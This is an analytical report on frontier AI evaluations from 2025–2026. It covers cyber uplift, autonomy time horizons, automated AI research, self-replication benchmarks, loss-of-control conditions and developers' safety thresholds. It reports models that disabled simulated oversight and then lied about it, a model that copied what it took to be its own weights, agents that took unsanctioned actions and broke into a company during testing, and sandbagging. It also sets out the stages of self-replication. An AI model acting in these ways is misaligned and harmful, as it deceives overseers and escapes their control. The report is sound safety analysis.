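In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, succeeding in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work. People still chose the targets and made the important decisions.

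The 80–90% figure measures how much of the work was automated, not how much the attack depended on each part. An operation can be 90% automated and still stop if nobody approves a few crucial steps. The estimate also comes from the company whose product the attackers used, and outsiders could not examine the full records. It is better evidence that attackers had begun to delegate most of the routine work than it is for the exact percentage.

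Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack in the real world. That changed in July, when agents in one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations broke into the AI company Hugging Face without a person directing the attack, as METR described in its August investigation.

In May 2025, the NCSC published a forecast of how AI would affect cyber threats up to 2027. The NCSC expected AI to make parts of cyber intrusion more effective and efficient, almost certainly leading to more frequent and more intense attacks, which fits what has happened since. It also considered fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks unlikely before 2027 and thought skilled people would have to remain involved. This now looks too cautious about capability, since a model compromised the simulated Zero Energy network without human help in 2026, although that network had no defenders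 and was therefore an easier target than the NCSC had in mind.

The agency's tone has since changed. The headline of NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026), from November, warns that the UK faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. After the Zero Energy results, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) said that progress in frontier models changes the risk calculation for all organisations. Engadget reports that the agency advised treating any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated. Most of its other advice was familiar, such as fixing known weaknesses quickly and taking old systems offline, but Haigh said it had become more urgent.

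The NCSC also received more reports of real AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Recent targets included the Canadian government, the European Commission and Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, some of whose online services were down for days.

These reports are weaker evidence about capability than the tests. "AI-assisted" can describe anything from a model drafting a convincing email to one running most of an intrusion, and investigators often can't see which tools an attacker used. Victims may also have become more likely to suspect AI and report it as public concern grew. But a sixfold rise in one month is large, and it came after models with much stronger cyber skills became available.

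## How far did autonomy advance, and could a model escape human control?

Evaluators call a model autonomous when it can pursue a goal through many steps without a person directing it, as the best models did on AISI's simulated company networks. The official assessments also look for it in long software tasks, AI research, and the skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers and keep running there. Skill at long tasks mostly determines how much work people can delegate to a model. Automated AI research could speed up progress in every other domain, and a model that could copy itself would be hard to switch off.

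By late 2025, models could complete many software tasks that take a person an hour or more, and they had some of the separate skills that self-replication requires. AISI and the International AI Safety Report still concluded that these models could not escape human control. No public evidence from 2026 shows a model escaping permanently, but some of the reasons the two assessments gave no longer hold.

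### Long software tasks

In late 2023, the best models succeeded less than 5% of the time on software tasks that would take a person at least an hour. By mid-2025, AISI found, they succeeded more than 40% of the time. AISI used experts' estimates of how long each task would take rather than timing people. The tasks were also well scoped, meaning someone had already decided what the software should do. Making that decision is often a large part of a programmer's job.

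The *International AI Safety Report* takes its figures from METR's time horizons, and two of them seem inconsistent. Its First Key Update put the best models' time horizon at over two hours, up from 18 minutes a year earlier, but the list of key developments in the February 2026 edition gave only half an hour.

| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Success on software tasks of an hour or more | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% (mid-2025) |
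| Length of task that models complete half the time | 18 minutes (2024) | Over 2 hours (2025) |
| Length of task that models complete reliably | Under 10 minutes (a year before the February 2026 edition) | About 30 minutes (February 2026 edition) |

The two task lengths differ because they correspond to different success rates. Bengio and colleagues write that the best systems succeeded half the time on tasks of just over two hours, but 80% of the time only on tasks of about 25 minutes. The first length is about five times the second, which is normal for METR's method. METR's curve, applied to these two figures, gives a success rate of about 65% on one-hour tasks and 36% on four-hour tasks. AISI used different tasks, but its result of over 40% covers all those of an hour or longer, so it is roughly what METR's results would predict.

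The time horizon rose from 18 minutes to over two hours in a year, a nearly sevenfold increase that means it doubled about every 4.4 months. This was faster than the trend behind the International Report's forecast. The February edition extended the average growth rate since 2019, a doubling every seven months, and projected that models could complete tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. At the seven-month rate, 18 minutes would have grown to only about an hour in a year. One year is a short period from which to infer a trend, but METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) had already suggested that the doubling time might have fallen to four months in 2024.

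METR wrote that post because all its original tasks involved software or research. It used less detailed data to look for similar trends elsewhere, including in self-driving and operating a computer through its screen. AISI cites METR's work as a sign that the trend holds across many domains, but the First Key Update notes that models performed worse at self-driving and computer use and that the evidence there was less robust. Models can also improve at similar rates in two domains while being much less capable in one of them. If a two-minute horizon and a two-hour horizon double at the same pace, the second will always be 60 times as long.

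### METR's measurements in 2026

In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models using a new set of tasks and Inspect, AISI's open-source evaluation framework. The new estimates mostly fell within the confidence intervals of the old ones. METR left out 19 older models, some because they were no longer available and others because they had been far from the frontier at release.

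Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 320 minutes in these estimates, although a correction METR made in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that tracks performance on over a hundred software tasks, and put the model's horizon at 16 hours or more. METR considers any value above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks.

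Sixteen hours is two working days, and only three months earlier Bengio and colleagues had listed multi-day projects among the tasks that most experts agreed general-purpose AI could not do independently. METR's result does not quite refute this, since it concerns tidy tasks and a 50% success rate, but it shows that the statement was quickly becoming outdated.

In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next round of results. The new suite includes more open-ended work and tasks that take people far longer than the original ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

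*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) raises a statistical objection that affects how to read the earlier growth. It reanalyses the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that tasks get steadily harder for AI as the logarithm of human working time increases. It finds that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly all equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

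The rise reported in the International Report, from under 10 minutes to about half an hour, falls almost entirely within this flat stretch, so a small improvement in the models could have produced it. This objection does not apply to the growth from two hours to 16 or more. If Fithian is right, the 2026 measurements are better evidence of substantial progress than some of the 2025 figures in the official reports.

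### Automated AI research

AI systems that could do AI research would speed up the development of their successors. Bengio and colleagues mention this feedback as one way progress could accelerate dramatically before 2030, though they also consider slower progress or a plateau plausible.

AISI tested models on simplified AI research tasks but published very little about them. These tasks are one of three components of the autonomy results in the Trends Report's opening chart, along with self-replication and more general precursor skills. The caption refers readers to the chapter on loss of control for more detail, but that chapter discusses only self-replication and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests). The report's text describes none of the research tasks and gives no success rate for them, though AISI could have given one without revealing much about the tasks.

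Most of the public evidence therefore comes from 2026 and from METR and the developers. In its November tests, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America connects these failures to the way developers train models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, works well in mathematics and coding because a computer can check the result. It is harder to apply to decisions such as choosing a research direction, because they may take months to prove right or wrong.

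OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, agents' success rate on its own researchers' work rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Results varied widely with the type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models.

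These rates are much lower than METR's horizons would suggest, since a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours should succeed on well over half of three-hour tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks favour tasks with a clear right answer, so forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice. He adds that the gap is growing, because from June to October the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time increased far more slowly than those forecasts predicted.

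OpenAI's figures support Naam on the level of skill but are mixed on speed. If its two groups of tasks take about three and six hours on average, fitting METR's curve to them gives a 50% horizon of just under an hour in March and a little over two hours in October. At that rate the horizon doubles about every five months, close to METR's own trend. The same calculation puts the 80% horizon at about a quarter of an hour in both months. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the data, but it agrees with Naam. Agents may be getting better at hard research tasks while remaining too unreliable to do easier ones unsupervised.

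Another approach is to measure whether research is producing better models faster. METR studied internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026 for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at nearly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI use but called that share very uncertain. Staff told METR that they mostly used AI as an assistant and that fully autonomous contributions were still rare.

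METR had much better access than outsiders normally get, but readers cannot check its reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR also notes that the estimate could be too high, because it relies on tasks that are easy to verify, where models are strongest, and because progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, staff said AI made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR gave these polls very little weight because one person's speed on a task does not translate directly into faster progress for a company.

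In a letter to the Prime Minister on 30 November 2026, AISI warned that using AI to develop AI could sharply accelerate progress as early as 2027 (Inc. Russia, 2026). The letter cites Anthropic's figure that Claude did most of the work on 26% of the company's research tasks in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. It also reports that the average OpenAI researcher directs agents that do almost six eight-hour days' worth of work every day. That figure measures the amount of work, not its value, and OpenAI's own success rates imply that much of it fails.

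The letter's statistics come largely from the developers. AISI says it does not know when or how much progress will speed up. Shortages of computing power or data could slow it, and so could models' difficulty interpreting ambiguous results. AISI also warns that even without full automation, if agents write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to do the checking. Any errors those systems miss could affect the next generation of models.

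### The skills needed for self-replication

AISI's benchmark RepliBench divides self-replication into four stages. A model would have to obtain its own weights, obtain computing power, copy itself onto the new machines, and keep access to them. The tasks include passing financial services' identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider.

AISI used 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations to track progress. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on these 11, while two frontier models succeeded more than 60% of the time by summer 2025. AISI does not explain how it chose the 11, so readers can't tell whether the other nine would show the same rise.

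An average over the whole benchmark is a poor measure of a model's chance of completing the process, because the model would need to succeed at every stage. In the third quarter of 2025, the five best models did well at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to copy themselves and keep their access. For example, a model that succeeded 90% and 80% of the time at two stages and 40% and 30% at the other two would average 60%, but if the stages were independent, it would complete all four only about 9% of the time.

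Ten independent attempts would raise the chance of at least one success to about 60%. But outside a test, a failed attempt could alert the model's operators or the cloud provider. AISI concluded that the models of 2025 were unlikely to replicate themselves in real-world conditions, because they would need to avoid detection and the test tasks were simplified.

Open-weight models could skip one of the stages, stealing their weights from the developer, because anyone can already download them. They would still need somewhere to run and a way to stay there. AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed models by at most eight months on METR's tasks.

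### Why the two assessments sound different

AISI emphasises how fast the scores rose, while the International Report (Bengio and colleagues, February 2026) emphasises what was still missing, stating that models "cannot reliably complete key steps required for self-replication". They differ partly because they draw on different models. The International Report illustrates its conclusion with AISI's results for OpenAI's GPT-4o, from May 2024, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. The newer of these was a year old when the report came out. AISI's later results had been public for less than seven weeks by then, which was probably too late to include them.

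More recent models would have raised the scores in the International Report's chart, but probably would not have changed its conclusion. AISI's five best models from mid-2025 were also weak at the later stages, and an average of 60% is not reliable. The remaining difference is mostly one of emphasis.

The International Report cites passing identity checks to get access to cloud computing as a skill that models lacked. This is a poor example because the checks are part of obtaining computing power, the stage at which AISI found models strongest. The caption to the report's own chart also describes high performance at that stage. Models may have failed these checks while doing well on related tasks, but copying themselves and keeping access would have been better examples of what they could not do.

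### What loss of control would require

The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Some experts consider this implausible, while others think it could lead to human extinction. The report argues that loss of control would require three conditions together: the capability to undermine human control, a propensity to use that capability harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the system the opportunity.

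Escaping human control would take much more than self-replication. A system would probably also have to make and carry out long-term plans, recognise when people are testing it, deceive them and get round monitoring. Researchers had seen simple forms of these behaviours by early 2026. Models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then gave false accounts of their actions. In at least one laboratory study, a model copied to new servers what researchers had presented as its own code and weights. But models usually failed in basic ways or got caught, and the International Report found no system that could combine these skills over a long period in the real world.

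Such experiments are better evidence of capability than of propensity, because an instruction to succeed at all costs encourages extreme behaviour. A harmful propensity could arise by accident during training. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location, because it had learned a different goal from the one they intended. A person could also deliberately direct a system to evade control.

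A model's opportunity to escape human control depends on what people let it do. An agent that can run code, spend money and create new cloud accounts has many more ways to cause trouble than a customer service chatbot. Bengio and colleagues conclude that AI systems lacked the capabilities to pose an immediate risk of loss of control.

The need for three conditions at once makes the danger seem remote only if the conditions are largely independent. If each had a 10% chance, all three would coincide 0.1% of the time. But more capable systems are more useful, so companies give them more access. The International Report also cites early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to exploit flaws in their training. If sufficient capability had a 10% chance, and its presence gave each of the other conditions a 50% chance, the combined probability would be 2.5%, or 25 times as high. These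 numbers are invented, but they show why it is risky to rely only on systems' lack of capability for protection.

### The argument after 2026

The most outdated claim is the International Report's statement that long-term autonomous operation was not yet feasible. METR's results are evidence against it, as is GPT-6.2 Astra's takeover of AISI's hardened network without human help, in runs that typically lasted about 15 hours. A model would need many of the same skills to copy itself to other machines and keep its access, so newer models would probably do better at the later stages of RepliBench. AISI doesn't appear to have published an updated trend that would confirm this. In OpenAI's data, however, agents fail more than half of their two-to-four-hour research tasks, so they would struggle with a long escape in which one mistake could give them away.

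Agents also acted against people's intentions outside simulations. In July 2026, agents took unsanctioned actions during AISI's tests, an incident that Taylor and colleagues cite as evidence that AI systems do not always behave as intended. The same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In both cases, the agents had some capability, some propensity and an opening that the evaluators had not meant to leave. People were able to stop the agents, so neither incident was a loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it. But the incidents make it harder to assume that harmful propensity appears only when researchers provoke it.

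Models are also getting more opportunity to escape human control. The median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents would have cost $2,400 at list prices in October, 62% more than in September. According to AISI's letter, companies increasingly use their most powerful models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. Governments and independent researchers could therefore learn late about the systems with the most access to AI research.

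Some sceptics about loss of control accept that capabilities will grow but expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. In May 2026, AISI warned that the foundations of such oversight would probably erode without intervention. It has since tracked those foundations in its pre-release tests of models, and Taylor and colleagues report that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected. In its letter to the Prime Minister, AISI wrote that researchers have no reliable evidence that existing safety mechanisms could keep more powerful models under control.

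## Which capability thresholds did the developers say their models had reached?

During 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released a model without being able to rule out that it could seriously help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. All three added safeguards, but none concluded that its model had reached the relevant threshold. None reported crossing a threshold in cyber attack or AI research that year, although Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro set off an early warning in cyber. In February 2026, OpenAI treated a model as High in cyber, and in September it said that another had reached Critical, the most serious level in its framework.

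### What the thresholds require

The table paraphrases the main thresholds in force for most of 2025. They come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025), Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (4 February 2025). Anthropic and Google DeepMind group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together as CBRN.

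| Threshold | Weapons | Cyber | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Gives novices meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attack, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant |
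| OpenAI, Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a regulated or new biological threat without human help | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets | Fully automates AI research |
| Anthropic, levels linked to ASL-3 | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make or obtain CBRN weapons and use them | No formal threshold | Fully automates the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic |
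| Google DeepMind, Critical Capability Levels | Significantly assists someone with few resources, substantially increasing their ability to cause mass casualties | Cuts the cost of high-impact attacks at least tenfold, or drastically cuts the cost of complete attacks on weakly defended organisations | Substantially speeds up AI progress, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate, or fully automates AI research at a competitive cost |

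ASL stands for AI Safety Level, Anthropic's name for a set of protections that becomes stricter as models become more capable.

Each of these thresholds is a claim about cause and effect, not a test score. For instance, a threshold may be that someone who would otherwise fail to make a weapon could succeed with the model's help. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) finds that most developers' weapons thresholds have three requirements. The users must be non-experts, the model must enable them to produce and deploy a weapon reliably, and its expert-level instruction must make a difference that is statistically significant and large enough to matter. Proving that a model meets all three would take a considerably larger trial than the Massachusetts one.

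The thresholds also use different points of comparison. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind's weapons threshold compares using the model with using no generative AI. Amazon's threshold, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes, is based on what a model adds to other publicly available research or tools. If those tools include rival chatbots, a model that only matches its competitors adds nothing and stays below the threshold, however dangerous they all are. The same model could be well above OpenAI's threshold, which uses a fixed baseline.

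Some of the wording is also too vague to test. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that it is unclear whether OpenAI's High threshold in biology and chemistry means enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Among a million people with basic technical training, 0.01% would be 100 people. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) found no clear link between OpenAI's thresholds and particular tests or scores.

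Even so, the developers broadly agree on what to worry about in biology. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes an emerging consensus on "non-expert uplift". The alternative is to limit risk numerically, based on the likelihood and severity of harm. This would measure the danger directly, but the forum considers it hard to apply because nobody can estimate those numbers reliably.

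### From test results to a decision

OpenAI starts with automated tests and decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. It can follow these with slower checks, such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies. An internal Safety Advisory Group then weighs all the evidence, including how sound the tests were, and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership. OpenAI calls this "holistic judgment", so a high score alone does not determine whether a model has reached a threshold.

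Google DeepMind runs "early warning evaluations", each with an alert threshold. A model that passes the threshold might reach the Critical Capability Level before the next tests, so the meaning of an alert depends on how often the company tests and how fast its models improve. After an alert, Google DeepMind has to assess how close the model is to the level and plan a response, which can include putting deployment on hold.

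Under Anthropic's policy, a model needs the stricter ASL-3 protections if it reaches a capability threshold. *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that a model also needs them if the company has not yet determined that it is sufficiently far below the threshold.

### The biology and chemistry decisions of 2025

In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became the first model that Anthropic released under ASL-3. The company wrote that it had not yet determined whether the model needed these protections. Its evidence included the planning trial described earlier. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did not require ASL-3, but that Anthropic had expected models in the near future to be increasingly likely to require it.

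Anthropic also adopted the protections early so that it could test and refine them before they became necessary. It said it might remove or adjust them if further evaluation showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. At the same time, it released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2, its baseline standard, which means it was willing to rule out the need for ASL-3 for Sonnet 4 but not for Opus 4. It did rule out the need for anything stricter than ASL-3 for Opus 4.

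OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer for its user, on 17 July. The company treated it as High capability in biology and chemistry, and did the same with GPT-5 in August. It described both decisions as precautionary and said it had no definitive evidence that either model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Until these decisions, OpenAI had been confident that its models were safe to deploy because of their limitations, as it wrote in its framework in April. OpenAI's biology tests cover the information someone would need at five stages, from the first idea to the release of a weapon. They also cover a model's ability to use tools directly, for example to order materials online, which was particularly relevant to a system like ChatGPT agent.

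OpenAI's framework neither lists nor defines "treated as High", the category OpenAI used. The framework gives three examples of what the Safety Advisory Group can do: find that a model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for more research. The list isn't exhaustive. A High designation in biology and chemistry mostly reflects what a model can do in biology, because OpenAI gives priority to biological tests and uses them as the indicator for both domains.

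Google DeepMind published the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) on 1 August. The model, a version of Gemini 2.5 that explores several lines of reasoning at once, reached the alert threshold for CBRN. Google DeepMind said it needed more study to determine whether the model had reached the Critical Capability Level itself.

Several kinds of evidence contributed to that conclusion:

- On multiple-choice questions, the model scored higher than the best earlier Gemini model on every benchmark.
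- On open-ended questions, it often gave more detailed answers than earlier models, and some were potentially usable. But it did not consistently get a user through all the most difficult steps.
- Eight internal and seven external experts tested specific attack scenarios. They estimated that the model gave substantially more help than web searches at some stages.
- Outside testers found some useful technical ability, but also occasional errors that only an expert would notice.

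The expert tests and the model's general capabilities were the main reasons for the alert. The experts estimated how much the model would help an attacker rather than observing novices in a laboratory, and they disagreed about how likely an attack was to succeed without the model. Google DeepMind did no open-ended assessment of chemistry in its internal evaluations, although its outside testers covered the subject.

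Help at "some stages" is hard to compare with a threshold that concerns a whole attack. Suppose a project has five independent stages, each with a 50% chance of success, so the chance of completing all five is about 3%. If a model raises the chance of success at two stages to 90%, the overall chance rises to about 10%. That is more than three times the original chance, but about 90% of attempts would still fail. Google DeepMind's definition does not specify whether "substantial increase" means a relative or an absolute change.

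### What "we cannot rule it out" means

The developers made these decisions because high test scores leave them without evidence that a model is safe but don't prove that it is dangerous. Google DeepMind, for example, considers the knowledge in its multiple-choice questions necessary but not sufficient for causing severe harm. A model that does badly on them is probably below the threshold, but one that does well could be on either side of it.

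They then have to act under uncertainty. Let q be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, L the expected harm that safeguards would prevent if it has, and C the cost of the safeguards. Safeguards are worthwhile if:

q × L > C

If the harm that safeguards would prevent is 1,000 times their cost, they are worth adding whenever the chance that the model has reached the threshold is above 0.1%. A developer can therefore be right to add them even if it believes its model is probably below the threshold.

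A developer that adds safeguards because it cannot rule out a dangerous capability might put the probability at 2% or at 60%, and no developer published a figure. Readers can easily mistake news that a company has "activated" a safety level for a finding that the model can help make a weapon.

Waiting for proof would be worse, because developers replace models faster than laboratory trials can produce results. A precautionary decision lets a developer release a model with protections and keep investigating.

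But the practice also gives companies little reason to finish investigating whether a model has crossed the threshold. Once the safeguards are in place, confirming that it has might bring unwelcome attention, and ruling this out would require evidence that is increasingly hard to obtain. The developer also decides how much doubt is enough to justify the safeguards. Anthropic's policy is the clearest here because it requires a model to be sufficiently far below the threshold, but Anthropic still has to judge what counts as "sufficiently".

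### Cyber and AI research in 2025

Google DeepMind first reported that a model had reached its alert threshold for Cyber Uplift Level 1 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, before Deep Think came out. A model at Level 1 cuts the cost of high-impact cyberattacks by at least a factor of ten. Deep Think also reached the alert threshold, but the company concluded that the model had not reached Level 1.

| Test for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Easy | Medium | Hard |
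|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous attack tasks solved | 73 of 76 | 13 of 13 | 3 of 13 |
| Tasks on key attack skills solved | 6 of 8 | 17 of 28 | 4 of 12 |

Google DeepMind counted a task as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of many attempts, and it allowed 50 attempts at each hard task in the key-skills test. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts. The tested model's failure on eight of the 12 hard tasks is therefore fairly strong evidence that it had little chance of solving those eight under those test conditions.

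Google DeepMind thus judged the threshold "undetermined" for weapons and "not reached" for cyber, although there had been an alert in both areas. The difference is defensible because the cyber tests are more realistic. But the company acknowledges that its autonomous attack tasks don't cover every phase of an attack, so it can't use them to rule out significant help to a human attacker. It used the key-skills tasks as a proxy for that kind of help, and cyber security experts reviewed the results before reaching a conclusion.

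OpenAI did not treat ChatGPT agent or GPT-5 as High in cyber. Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold for judging Claude Opus 4. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that Anthropic later set out risk tiers for cyber attacks in a separate compliance framework, but did not explicitly link them to thresholds. Factors in these tiers include an attack's novelty, persistence and degree of automation.

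No developer reported reaching a threshold for AI research in 2025. OpenAI didn't treat either of its models as High in self-improvement, and Anthropic concluded that Opus 4 could not fully replace an entry-level researcher. Google DeepMind tested Deep Think on five tasks from RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine learning research, leaving out two that required internet access. The model's average score was 0.96, on a scale where 1 matches a carefully written human solution. But it performed below human experts overall, and the tasks were simpler than much real research.

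Google DeepMind answered "no" to whether the model could fully automate AI research, but only "likely no" to whether it could substantially speed it up. It reasoned that a model so far from automating research probably couldn't accelerate much of it either. The second answer is less certain because a tool can save researchers a lot of time even if it can't replace them.

Google DeepMind also tested whether Deep Think could undermine human control. The model solved three of 11 challenges on recognising and using facts about its own situation, and one of four on acting without detection. The company concluded that the model had reached neither of the two relevant capability levels.

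### How the frameworks changed

Developers can change their thresholds as well as their models. OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its framework removed the "low" and "medium" ratings, including the "medium" it had given o1 for biological risk. The revision also dropped persuasion and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for further research. OpenAI said it dropped persuasion because the risk did not fit its criteria for severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

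Google DeepMind rewrote its thresholds on 22 September 2025, seven weeks after it had left the question about Deep Think open. The weapons level in version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) covers people with low to medium resources, whereas the earlier level covered only those with low resources. It applies only if the model's help would cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The company also dropped its separate level for autonomous cyber attack and the criterion of a tenfold cost reduction. Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened the definitions to identify the threats that most needed strict handling.

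The new wording ties the thresholds more directly to harm but makes them harder to check. A study could try to estimate a tenfold fall in cost. Expected harm also depends on how many people attempt an attack and how well society can defend itself, so a model could cross the threshold because those conditions changed. The old version of the AI research level applied if a model "can or has been used" to speed up progress substantially, while the new version applies only if it "has been used" to do so. The company can therefore confirm that a model has reached this level only after the acceleration has happened.

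On 17 April 2026, Google DeepMind added a tier below its Critical Capability Levels in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The new Tracked Capability Levels cover significant but not severe harm. For example, a model that helps with a smaller chemical attack could reach the tracked level for weapons but not the critical one. Google DeepMind also reused the definition of its old first level for undermining human control as a tracked level. When a model reaches that level, the company now periodically assesses the risk, including from high-risk internal use.

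Under the frameworks, what a developer must do when a model reaches a threshold can also depend on its competitors. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. It must show that lowering them would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind considers whether a model would add much risk beyond what is already available.

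Anthropic's policy also became more dependent on what competitors do. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause development whenever the company lacked adequate safeguards. It would now not pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. The rationale for such clauses is that one company's restraint achieves little if others release equally capable models, but they also mean that crossing the same threshold can have different consequences at different times.

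### What the developers reported in 2026

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cyber on 5 February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. It called this a precaution, as it had with its earlier biology decisions. In August, it said it could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical. On 1 September, it said Astra was its first model at that level.

Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached the company's cyber alert threshold but not the Critical Capability Level, according to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to AI companies' documents.

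Anthropic's new policy has separate thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The higher one, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, even though the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, because help with known weapons does not meet this threshold. Anthropic also reported that it had found no sustained doubling in the speed of its AI research.

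The following table lists the main conclusions in date order.

| Developer and model | Domain | Date | Conclusion | Stated certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | CBRN | May 2025 | Released under ASL-3 | Need for ASL-3 not yet determined |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | Biology and chemistry | 17 July 2025 | Treated as High | Precaution, no definitive evidence |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | CBRN | 1 August 2025 | Alert threshold reached | Could not rule out the Critical Capability Level |
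| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Cyber | 1 August 2025 | Alert threshold still met, after Gemini 2.5 Pro first reached it | Critical Capability Level not reached |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | AI research | 1 August 2025 | Below both levels | "No" for automation, "likely no" for acceleration |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Biology and chemistry | August 2025 | Treated as High | Precaution, no definitive evidence |
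| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | Cyber | 5 February 2026 | Treated as High | Precaution |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Cyber | Early 2026 | Alert threshold reached | Critical Capability Level not reached |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | Chemical and biological weapons | June 2026 | Below CB-2 | Judged not to have crossed the threshold |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Cyber | 1 September 2026 | Critical | Stated as reached |

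Astra is the only model in the table whose developer moved from saying "we cannot rule it out" to saying the model had reached the threshold. This probably happened in cyber because a model can demonstrate an attack on a test system without a human trial.

The designation also had heavier consequences than the earlier ones. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI committed to halt further development of any model that reached the Critical level until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It had not yet specified any, but said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. Under that rule, OpenAI could continue developing Astra only after specifying those safeguards.

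## Do the official findings support the developers' conclusions?

In biology, the official findings support the precautions developers took in 2025, but also suggest that some could have come sooner. In cyber, the findings are compatible with the developers' view that no model reached a threshold that year. AISI and the International AI Safety Report provided too little information about chemistry and AI research to support or contradict the developers' conclusions. Neither stated whether a particular model from 2025 had reached its developer's threshold.

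| Domain | What AISI found | What the International Report concluded in February 2026 | What developers decided |
|---|---|---|---|
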